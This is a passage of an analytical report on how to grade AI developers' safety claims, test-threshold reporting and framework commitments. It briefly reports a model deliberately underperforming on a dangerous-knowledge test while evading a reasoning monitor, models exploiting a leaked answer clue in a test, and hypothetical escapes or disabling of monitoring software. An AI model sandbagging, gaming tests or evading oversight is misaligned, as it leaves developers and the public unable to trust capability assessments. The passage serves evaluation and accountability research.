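| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 |

Statement A gets one point for naming an activity and no others, because "extensive" isn't a quantity. Statement B describes the work better, since time sheets showing 12 testers or 300 hours would prove it false. But it is still an activity claim, so a reader can't tell from it whether the model is safe.

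Statement C is a result claim. Another team could ask the model the same 200 questions under the same rules, and if it succeeded on 60 of them, the developer would have to explain the difference. A full score doesn't mean that the model is safe, or even that the result is good, since the same wording with 190 successes would also score 8. Whether 6 out of 200 is acceptable depends on what the questions were and what someone could do with the answers.

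### Sums and the weakest element

Adding up the points lets strong elements make up for a missing one. A claim that fully describes the method, quantity and conditions but omits the outcome gets 6 out of 8. The claim "In red-teaming with several hundred harmful requests and safeguards on, the model complied with 3%" gets one point each for method, quantity and conditions, and two for the outcome. Its total is 5, so it ranks below the claim that reports no outcome.

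A grader can instead give each claim the score of its weakest element. The claim without an outcome then gets 0 and the rough but complete one gets 1, which is a better order for a reader who wants to know about the model. This rule also fits how the elements depend on each other, since detail about the conditions cannot replace an outcome.

The weakest-element rule has its own drawbacks. It gives statements A and B the same zero, although B is much easier to check. If most claims in a card lack one element, nearly all of them get 0, and a developer's scores don't improve when it starts to publish hours and numbers of testers. One doubtful decision about one element can also determine the whole score.

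It is better to publish all four scores and require a minimum score on each element. For example, a grader could call something a checkable result claim only if no element scores 0, and use the sum only to compare claims that pass. Even then, the sum is a rough guide, because the points rank the levels within each element, but going from 0 to 1 on quantity may not be worth as much as going from 0 to 1 on outcome.

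### Why averages mislead

Averaging scores over a whole document can also hide vagueness about the gravest risk. Suppose a system card makes ten claims about refusals in ten languages, each scoring 8, and one claim about biological weapons that scores 1. Its average is 7.4. A second card makes eleven claims on the same subjects, all scoring 6, so its average is 6. The first card looks better, although its claim about biological weapons is much vaguer.

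The order also depends on how the analyst split the text. If the ten claims about refusals count as one, the first card's average drops to 4.5 and the second card's stays at 6, although neither card's text has changed. Real cards are uneven enough for this to matter, as Khuu's group found with the GPT-5 card. A grader can limit this problem by reporting scores by subject and showing the lowest score for each severe risk.

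Averages can also hide change. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), Anthropic had an overall score of 2.67 on a scale where an A is 4.0. In the summer of 2026 it had 2.66. A reader of those two numbers would conclude that nothing had happened, but all six of the underlying grades had changed. Risk assessment fell from B to C+ and information sharing from A- to B+, while the other four grades rose. Someone who wants to know how well Anthropic tests its models would care most about the drop in risk assessment, and that is exactly what the average conceals. (The institute had also added two indicators and a new reviewer in the meantime, so some of the changes may come from the grading.)

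The best-known average in this field has the opposite problem. It changed a lot, partly because the questions changed. The mean score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. Wan and colleagues interpret the 2025 drop as a decline in transparency. But 55 of the 100 questions that year were new, 36 were modified, split or merged from old ones, and only nine were unchanged. Stanford University (2025) also pointed to the change in criteria when it announced the results.

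The team deliberately made some questions stricter in 2025. Under the 2024 rules, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation". The 2025 rules require a list of the capabilities that the company specifically trained for, so the same disclosure could lose that point.

The 2025 edition was also the first to include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, according to the project's official page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. All 14 companies submitted their own reports in 2024, but only seven of 13 did in 2025, and companies that write their own reports score considerably higher.

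Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, published figures for its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The 17-point drop alone doesn't show how much of the decline is real. A fairer comparison would apply the 2025 questions to the 2024 documents, or compare both years on the nine unchanged questions, though nine may be too few to establish a trend.

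### Cohen's kappa

All of these scores depend on people or programs applying the rules in the same way. The usual check is to have two coders score the same claims independently and compare the results. Suppose they sort 50 claims into specific and vague:

| | Coder 2: specific | Coder 2: vague | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder 1: specific** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **Coder 1: vague** | 5 | 15 | 20 |
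| **Total** | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The two coders agree on 35 of the 50 claims, so the observed agreement is 0.70. They would agree on some claims by chance. Coder 1 labels 60% of claims specific and coder 2 labels 50% specific. If they assigned labels at random at those rates, both would choose "specific" for 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 of the claims and "vague" for 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50.

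**Cohen's kappa**, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far the coders got beyond chance, as a share of the distance they could have gone:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On a widely used scale from 1977, Landis and Koch call values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", although they admitted the divisions are arbitrary. In this example, one coder would report that 60% of the developer's claims are specific and the other would report 50%, so a ten-point difference between two developers would mean little if a different coder had graded each.

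Kappa matters most when one category is much more common than the other. About 85% of the cards with risk sections in Rao's study had no substantive content. A coder who marked them all "empty" without opening any would agree with a careful coder about 85% of the time. Chance agreement would be the same, so kappa would be 0.

Wan and colleagues report 89.4% raw agreement for their index. Two team members scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and question, and they disagreed on 138. If both gave points at about the rate of the initial or the final scores, they would agree by chance 52% to 57% of the time, and kappa would be roughly 0.75 to 0.78. That is still high, as one would expect from yes-or-no questions with written notes and examples.

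Ordinary kappa is poorly suited to the 0-to-2 rubric because it treats a disagreement between 0 and 2 as no worse than one between 1 and 2. Weighted kappa, which Cohen published in 1968, penalises larger gaps more heavily. It is worth calculating separately for each element, because coders will probably agree more often on whether a claim contains a number than on whether its conditions are detailed enough to set up a similar test.

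The pattern of disagreement can also help the coders improve the rules. In the example, coder 1 chose "specific" in 10 of the 15 disputed cases, so that coder probably applies a looser standard. The coders can compare those cases and add examples to the rules, but they then need to code a new set of claims, because recoding the old set would mostly measure how well they remember the discussion.

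## Checking what result would have changed a test report's conclusion

A developer can give a test's method, quantity, conditions and outcome in full and still draw a conclusion that no score would have overturned. "The model answered 48% of the questions correctly" is a result claim, and an outsider who has the questions can check it. To conclude from that score that the model is not dangerous, the developer must also decide which scores would indicate danger. Readers can't check the conclusion unless the developer publishes that decision.

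### From a score to "not dangerous"

In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI explains how it gets from test scores to a risk level for biology. The threat it considers is a novice trying to create a known biological weapon. It believes one of the novice's main obstacles is a lack of practical laboratory skill, especially the kind people learn only by doing the work, and it uses four sets of questions as a proxy for that skill. OpenAI compares the model's score on each set with a reference level, usually the score of a strong human expert, and combines the four comparisons into a judgement about the model. It uses that judgement to help decide which safeguards the model needs.

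Any of these steps can fail even when the scores are accurate. Laboratory skill might not be the main obstacle, or the questions might be a poor test of it. The reference level might be too high, or the developer might combine the comparisons badly.

Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 48% on a virology test, plus or minus 3 points, and concludes that the model could not meaningfully help a novice. If the score had been 70%, the developer might have concluded the opposite. Or it might have kept its conclusion, on the grounds that answering questions is very different from working in a laboratory. A reader who has only the 48% can't tell which it would have done, and a smaller margin of error wouldn't help. Popper saw the same weakness in Adler's theory, which could explain the case of any child.

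Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, tells readers to ask what a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. It distinguishes a criterion, which a test can measure directly (such as accuracy in arithmetic), from a construct, which it can't (such as intelligence). Companies often test a criterion but make a claim about a construct. One of the guide's examples is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often cite to support inflated claims about a model's reasoning.

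Stanford HAI is mostly concerned with companies that overstate what their models can do. A developer who concludes that a model is not dangerous may instead understate what it can do, by inferring from a narrow test that the model lacks a broad ability. A low score supports that inference only if the test is easier than the real task. Someone who can't pass a written driving test probably can't drive safely, but someone who fails a racing exam might still drive well.

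A low score also means little if the model wasn't trying. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. OpenAI concludes that it would probably be unable to catch covert underperformance reliably. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment doesn't show that it underperformed on other tests, but any conclusion drawn from a low score assumes that it didn't.

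### The STREAM standard

The most detailed standard for reporting such tests comes from McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. The authors include researchers at the policy institute GovAI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They drafted the standard from an earlier checklist and revised it with comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Version 1 applies to benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) on chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

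| Group | Criteria | Examples of what the developer has to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat the test relates to, a sample question, and which scores would show that the model has or lacks the capability |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, their format, and how people or programs graded the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The version tested, the safeguards in force, and the prompts and tools used |
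| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, margins of error, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did, or why there is no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion, what would have changed it, how long staff had to consider the results, and any disagreements among them |

For each criterion, McCaslin and colleagues set a minimum and a further requirement for full credit. A report gets 1 point if it meets the minimum and all or most of the rest, 0.5 if it meets the minimum but lacks other important information, and 0 if it doesn't meet the minimum. Partial efforts earn credit, but strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every applicable criterion.

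The information also has to be in the report itself. A developer gets no credit for a human comparison that appears only in the paper that introduced the test. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, an outside party can attest to it instead. A high score shows only that the reporting is good, since a developer could fully describe a badly designed test.

Two of the criteria concern what would have changed the conclusion. One requires the developer to state, for each test, at least whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the dangerous capability. For full credit, the developer has to give the score ranges that would count as strong evidence, explain why, and state whether it chose them before or after running the test.

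In the standard's invented example, a multiple-choice test on laboratory troubleshooting has a threshold of 60%, the average score of science undergraduates. The test is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that does worse than the students almost certainly lacks expert skill. A score below 60% therefore "rules out" the capability, but a score above 60% doesn't "rule in" the capability, so the developer has to test further. Ruling a capability in can need a different threshold from ruling it out, or even a different test.

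The other criterion requires the developer to state what results or other evidence could have significantly changed the report's overall conclusion, including the combination of results that would have put the model above the risk threshold. For full credit, the developer also has to state whether it registered these conditions beforehand, publicly or with a credible outside party. On a literal reading, a developer that admits it registered nothing could still get full credit, because STREAM grades what developers disclose.

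The example for this criterion is a developer that would have moved its model to a higher risk tier if at least three of five conditions had held:

- The model beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks.
- It improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.
- Red-teamers get past the safeguards at least 40% of the time.
- Internal testers find a major increase in the threat in at least four scenarios.
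- More than half of an expert panel calls for stronger safeguards.

If two of these held, a reader would know that one more would have reversed the conclusion, which thresholds for the separate tests could not show.

### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM, a standard all three had helped write, to score the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developers had published these reports before STREAM existed, so the scores reflect ordinary practice rather than attempts to comply. The reports were also among the most detailed of their time, and some other companies had published nothing comparable.

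For most tests, two of the three authors independently scored every criterion and wrote down their reasons. Only one did so for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for lack of time. All three then met to settle disagreements, by consensus where they could and by majority vote in a few cases. Before finalising the results, they sent them to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections. They found some subjective judgement unavoidable, even with STREAM's written rules.

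Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and for automated grading, so Reed and colleagues counted 23 in all. Between them, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 and fully met eight. For any single test, however, Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 applicable criteria and Google at most 5 of 19. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for a test on laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. Developers could therefore improve considerably by copying one another's practices.

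None of the reports met the other seven criteria. Among these, Reed and colleagues single out sample questions, full details of elicitation, and falsification conditions. Two of the companies had part of what falsification conditions require. OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally, and Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests. But Anthropic did not directly state how different results would have combined into a higher or lower risk level.

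The Gemini report shows that a precise score is of little help without a reference level. Google gave confidence intervals for its virology score, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not, but it compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues looked up how human experts had done on the same six tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison favours the model, because the experts had taken a harder version of that test. These scores don't prove that the model was dangerous. If it had included this comparison, though, Google would have needed to explain why expert-level results were compatible with its conclusion.

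Reed and colleagues caution that three reports from one season may not represent the industry. They also had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

### One virology test in two formats

A threshold also has to specify the format of the test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in laboratory experiments. A reader would conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at this. When SecureBio later tested both models in the format it recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

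OpenAI had used a format in which the model chooses a single answer. In the recommended format, the model has to pick out every true statement and no false ones, and a partly correct set earns nothing. Guessing helps far less in this format. With four options and one right answer, a random guess succeeds a quarter of the time. A random guess at which of four statements are true succeeds once in 16 tries, and with ten statements once in 1,024. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version had reached its saturation point, beyond which it no longer separates better models from worse ones. (OpenAI also used an early version with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole drop from 59%.)

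The meaning of these scores depends on which human results a reader compares them with. SecureBio's 36 virology experts averaged 22.1% in the recommended format. The fair comparison is with o3's 44%, which is about twice the experts' average, not with its 59%. In the Astra card, OpenAI uses this format and an indicative threshold of 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Both o3 and o1 would have exceeded that threshold.

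OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation in the o3 report, because SecureBio published the recommendation later. OpenAI disclosed that it used the single-answer format but didn't explain how that choice might affect the result. It clearly explained this for another test, which it had changed from multiple choice to open answers.

### Six conclusions without a stated threshold

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, reviewed the same three companies' conclusions on biological and cyber risks. In most cases, the companies concluded that their models were below the danger level, but they usually did not explain why the results supported this.

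| Company and risk | Main evidence | What was missing, according to Stein-Perlman |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | o3 matched or beat experts on three of four tests, and OpenAI called the other nearly saturated | Why this put o3 "on the cusp" of the danger level and not above it |
| Google DeepMind, biology | Six multiple-choice tests, and red-teaming described only in outline | A human comparison, and whether a model better than experts could still be safe |
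| Anthropic, biology | Tests of Claude Sonnet 4, many with thresholds | What most of the thresholds meant, and which tests decided the matter |
| OpenAI, cyber | 70% on professional-level hacking challenges, for the research agent Deep Research | What score would indicate danger |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Scores low enough to suggest safety | The thresholds |
| Anthropic, cyber | Opus 4 solved one of one easy and one of three medium network challenges, and did "generally" better than an earlier model on three larger exercises | The results on the larger exercises, and why they ruled out danger |

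The omission matters more for OpenAI's biology results than for Google's cyber results. Google's scores were low enough that most plausible thresholds would have led to the same conclusion. OpenAI's scores were at or above expert level, so its conclusion depended almost entirely on reasoning it hadn't published.

Stein-Perlman also noticed a change in how Anthropic interpreted one biology test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic wrote that the test was saturated and could no longer rule out danger. For Claude 4, it did not repeat this view or mention having held it. A condition registered before testing would have made such a change easy to see.

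Stein-Perlman wanted companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, and added, "That should be easy." Stein-Perlman made this criticism in a short, informal post, but Reed and colleagues reached a similar result by scoring the reports systematically. The two findings are not fully independent, because they cover largely the same documents and Stein-Perlman had given feedback on STREAM.

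### Judgement and secrecy

Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to decide by overall judgement. Nobody yet knows how much weight each test deserves, and a rule fixed in advance can go wrong in ways that only the results reveal. For example, OpenAI used to give its models five candidate proteins and ask which would bind to a target, without saying how many were right. While testing early versions of Astra, it found that some had worked out the number from a setting whose name included the phrase "single_true". If that clue had helped a model pass OpenAI's indicative threshold of 30%, a mandatory rule would have forced OpenAI to act on a flawed result.

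Thresholds can also involve sensitive information. To explain why a certain score would mean danger, a developer may have to describe which step in making a weapon is hardest and how the model could help with it. OpenAI, for instance, tests its safeguards against three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker. It shows them to selected outside parties but doesn't publish them.

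Reed and colleagues answer the first objection by saying that thresholds don't have to bind. A developer could publicly register an indicative set of results that would signal substantially more risk than it expects, and still revise its interpretation when it learns something new. McCaslin and colleagues likewise let developers change a registered interpretation as long as they acknowledge the change. A developer that crosses its own threshold could then keep its conclusion, but it would have to explain why in public. In the protein example, OpenAI could have cited the leaked clue.

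This answer is convincing, but a bad result refutes much less under an indicative threshold than under a binding one, because the developer can always explain it away. An indicative threshold is still better than none, since readers can judge the explanation.

Secrecy is a better reason to withhold a scenario than to withhold a number. In the Astra card, OpenAI publishes thresholds for all eight of its current biology tests without publishing the scenarios. For numbers that are sensitive, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a later scheme for reporting evaluations, mentions hashes of a private registration. The developer would write its thresholds in a file before testing and publish only the file's hash. Afterwards it would show the file to an outside party, who could recompute the hash to confirm that nobody had altered it. The file would also need some random text, or anyone could find a threshold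 between 0 and 100% by hashing every possible value.

*Evaluation Cards* also covers unreported evaluations, a problem that thresholds don't solve. A condition such as "three of five tests" means little if the developer ran eight and published five. NIST, the US standards agency, is also developing guidance on automated benchmark evaluations and took comments on a draft until March 31, 2026.

### OpenAI's biology thresholds in late 2026

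OpenAI's card for Astra, published in September 2026, contains much of what was missing in 2025. For the High level, which concerns help for novices, OpenAI gives a threshold for each test and explains where it comes from. Three of the thresholds are the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile. The threshold for the tacit knowledge test is the score experts would get as a group if their most common answer to each question counted as the group's answer.

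| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Open-ended protocol questions | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI counts three of the four tests as above the threshold and treats the model as High as a precaution. Astra declined to answer many questions, and OpenAI counts those as correct so that it doesn't underestimate the model. Without that adjustment, only two tests would be above the threshold. OpenAI also says that further studies of how much the model helps people with real laboratory work could still overturn the classification.

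For the higher Critical level, which concerns help for experts who want to create new threats, OpenAI uses four tests of biological prediction. Astra didn't reach the threshold on any of them, so OpenAI concludes that the model isn't Critical. Astra came closest on a test of predicting whether modified viral shells would package successfully, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI writes that thresholds for the other three tests were difficult to set. It based them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change its thresholds as it learns more.

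A reader can therefore see how far each score was from the threshold, which was impossible with the o3 report. OpenAI still doesn't give a rule for combining the tests. Three out of four meant High and none out of four meant not Critical, but OpenAI doesn't state what one or two would have meant. This may soon matter because OpenAI is considering retiring two of the High tests as saturated, and Astra is above the threshold on only one of the remaining two.

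OpenAI also doesn't state whether it set the thresholds before it saw Astra's scores. A strict grader could therefore deny the card even partial credit on STREAM's falsification criterion, because the minimum for partial credit includes stating which combination of results would have changed the conclusion. A more generous grader would accept "none above the threshold" as implying that some number above it would have mattered.

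OpenAI is less open about AI self-improvement. Astra scored 78.05% on a test of finding real bugs in the company's own research experiments, and OpenAI writes that this is below its indicative threshold for High capability. OpenAI doesn't give the threshold in the text, so a reader can't tell how far below it Astra scored.

### A conclusion that changed

For cyber risks, OpenAI defines the Critical level in words. A model reaches that level if it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

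OpenAI had rated earlier models High, but test results led it to a different conclusion for Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that, after evaluations over the previous few days, OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, it confirmed the Critical rating and reported that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

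The evidence included attacks Astra developed without expert guidance on a widely used browser and an operating system. Its first successful browser attack took 29 hours, but the experts then found that the test version lacked some of the official version's security measures. Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours.

Even so, readers could not have derived the rating from the definition. It is unclear how many systems count as "many", and the two main demonstrations covered one browser and one operating system. Irregular, an outside security firm, reported that Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in finding and exploiting real vulnerabilities, but saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, but a developer that wanted to avoid the Critical rating could have cited the word "many" and the lack of successful attacks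 on fully hardened targets.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic has moved away from thresholds for single capabilities. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the policy it adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk. Anthropic can still state what would change its assessment, because STREAM's falsification criterion accepts any kind of evidence. But readers can no longer expect to find the answer by comparing a score with a threshold.

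Anthropic does change its overall assessments in response to evidence. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", explaining that it had become less certain after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Readers learned that such incidents could change the rating only after it had changed, and the words "low" and "very low" don't indicate how many more incidents would raise it to the next level.

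Some of Anthropic's conclusions rest on comparisons between models. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 "does not advance our capability frontier" compared with its more capable models. Evidence that Sonnet 5 outperforms those models could refute this claim. When results are mixed, it is harder to say what would refute a comparison. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 matches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on many evaluations and beats them on some, so the judgement that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5 depends on how much each evaluation counts.

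Stein-Perlman objected to this kind of argument in 2025, when Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. A model isn't safe just because it is weaker than another, particularly as Anthropic thought Opus 4 might have dangerous capabilities. The argument works better when the developer has already shown that the stronger model is acceptable with the same safeguards, but the reader then has to check that earlier assessment. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a "ratcheting" effect, in which each model looks acceptable next to an increasingly capable predecessor while the absolute danger rises.

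The criticisms of Google all concern Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, so they don't show how Google handles thresholds for its 2026 models. OpenAI's practice changed enough between o3 and Astra that we can't assume Google's stayed the same.

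## Grading promises in safety frameworks

A safety framework consists mostly of commitments. Before a commitment falls due, a grader can only assess whether anyone could tell if the company broke it.

### Six questions to ask of a commitment

A commitment is checkable if it specifies who has to act, what triggers the duty, exactly what they have to do, by when, who decides whether the trigger has occurred, and what an outsider would see if the company broke the promise.

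Many commitments leave most of the six questions unanswered. For example, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, writes in its June 2026 framework that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if it determines that running the system would "materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a risk" (xAI, 2026). The table compares this commitment with an invented version that answers all six questions.

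| Question | xAI's wording | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | "We" | The head of safety |
| What is the trigger? | A material and unjustifiable increase in the likelihood of a risk | A model gets out of a test environment and reaches outside systems |
| What must they do? | They "may" shut the system down | Withdraw the model from all use, inside and outside the company |
| By when? | No deadline | Within 24 hours, with a public notice within seven days |
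| Who decides? | xAI | A safety committee confirms the escape, and a named outside reviewer approves any restart |
| What would an outsider see? | Nothing, since xAI may shut the system down or leave it running | A model still on sale after the deadline, or an escape that becomes known without a notice |

The biggest problem with xAI's sentence is the word "may", because xAI can't break a promise that lets it choose whether to act. Under the rewritten version, the company could still avoid the duty by never confirming an escape, and a rigid rule might force it to withdraw a model over a trivial incident. But an employee or outside investigator who learned of an escape would know what the company should have done.

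Precise promises make small lapses visible. In a review of its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline and that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed work. That explanation may well be right, but the missed deadline also shows why a company might prefer looser wording. A three-day delay would not break a promise to run evaluations "regularly".

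### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' commitments against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers come from SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (with safeguards, for example) and governance. Each score runs from 0%, for a framework that doesn't mention the subject, to 100%, for an exemplary account. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

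| Company | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 51% | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% |

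One criterion asks how a company would discover kinds of risk it hasn't thought of yet. The chipmaker NVIDIA wrote that it may test for "emerging risks", but didn't describe a process for finding them. No company scored more than 10% on this criterion, which is the score for a framework that barely mentions the subject. Meta scored 41% on risk modelling, the highest of any company on that criterion. It committed to working out threat scenarios for each catastrophic outcome and gave examples, such as an automated break-in to a fully patched corporate network.

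Stelling and colleagues scored "we may consider" lower than "we will". They found that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will decide, judge whether its planned response is adequate, or tell whether it kept its word. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

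The focus on wording affects the ranking. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind, while another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they considered only the frameworks, and that Google relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24%.

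These scores don't measure conduct. A company can score well with a threshold that is far too high or a promise that it later ignores. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card, after it had committed to sharing evaluation results, as an example of poor follow-through. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, could report the omission within days because anyone can see that a document is missing. In the framework it published the next month, xAI lists benchmark results among the things it "may publish", so a second omission would be harder to call a breach.

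### Standards from aviation and nuclear power

The 65 criteria adapt practices that industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance developed over decades, often by learning from accidents. AI developers can't yet estimate, for instance, how likely a model is to help someone start an epidemic, so a low score may reflect immature science rather than evasive writing. Stelling and colleagues partly accept this, calling their standard aspirational and saying that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they add that some harms from AI could be irreversible, which would leave no chance to learn from accidents.

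Comparing the companies with one another gives a better answer to the objection. A company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median, without writing anything that another AI company hadn't already written. The gap is widest in governance, where this combined best is 75% and the median is 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, although saying who will audit a decision requires no new science. In risk analysis, the combined best is only 28%. The objection is therefore reasonable for estimates of risk, but very weak for questions of who acts, who decides and by when.

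### The White House commitments

Vague promises are also hard to score consistently. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments that the White House had drafted. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what the question asked, so a zero can mean either that it broke the promise or that it published no evidence of keeping it. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

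Some promises were fairly concrete. For example, a reader can look up whether a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its AI systems. Yet companies averaged only 34.4% on the commitment on outside reporting, and eight scored zero. Wang and colleagues found the low scores surprising because a company that offers such rewards has a strong incentive to advertise them.

Other promises were so vague that Wang and colleagues had to decide what would count as keeping them. In one sentence, the companies committed "generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children, among other things. The researchers gave credit for empowering safety teams only if a company had a named team with adequate resources or real authority, and only Google and Inflection passed. They gave credit for protecting children if a company had taken constructive steps, even if its other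 conduct worked against that goal. Meta got the point for its partnerships with two child protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The two promises were about equally vague, so how strictly a company was judged depended on the researchers.

A clear promise can also produce a misleading score if it doesn't fit the company. The average for watermarking and similar labels on audio and images was 92.2%, largely because companies that make no such models got the points automatically. Among the eight companies that do make them, it was 83.9%. The lowest average was for protecting model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, at 17%. (The paper also gives this figure as 22.9%, but eleven companies scored zero and none of the others exceeded 66.7%, so the average can't be above 21%.)

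Two researchers independently scored every question and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores. Wang and colleagues say the commitments' ambiguous wording was a core source of disagreement. If both researchers gave points at about the average rate, Cohen's kappa would be roughly 0.51, well below the 0.75 to 0.78 estimated for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The index's team wrote its own questions, while Wang's group had to work with the government's wording. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

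### xAI's honesty threshold

A commitment can be precise and still require very little. In August 2025, xAI (2025) made it a condition of deployment that a model's dishonesty rate be "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a public benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. A model that lies in 49% of cases would pass, even though the commitment specifies a method, a number and the decision that depends on the result, and an outsider can run the benchmark on the released model.

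According to The Decoder, the dishonesty rate on MASK rose from 0.43 for Grok 4 to 0.49 for Grok 4.1 with reasoning and 0.46 without. The new model was less honest by xAI's own measure, but the threshold still didn't require the company to do anything. MASK has 1,000 questions, according to xAI's (2025) model card, so chance alone could shift the result by about three percentage points either way. The true rate could have been above the limit, and xAI hadn't specified how it would treat a result that close.

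Passing also shows little about loss of control, the risk xAI used MASK to assess. A model could answer questions honestly and still switch off the software that monitors it.

In the same framework, xAI set a stricter limit for biology and chemistry, requiring a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. Anyone could test the lenient limit, but outsiders couldn't check this one because the queries came from an internal benchmark. A grader who scored both limits on specificity alone would miss the difference in strictness, so it helps to record separately how badly a model could behave and still pass.

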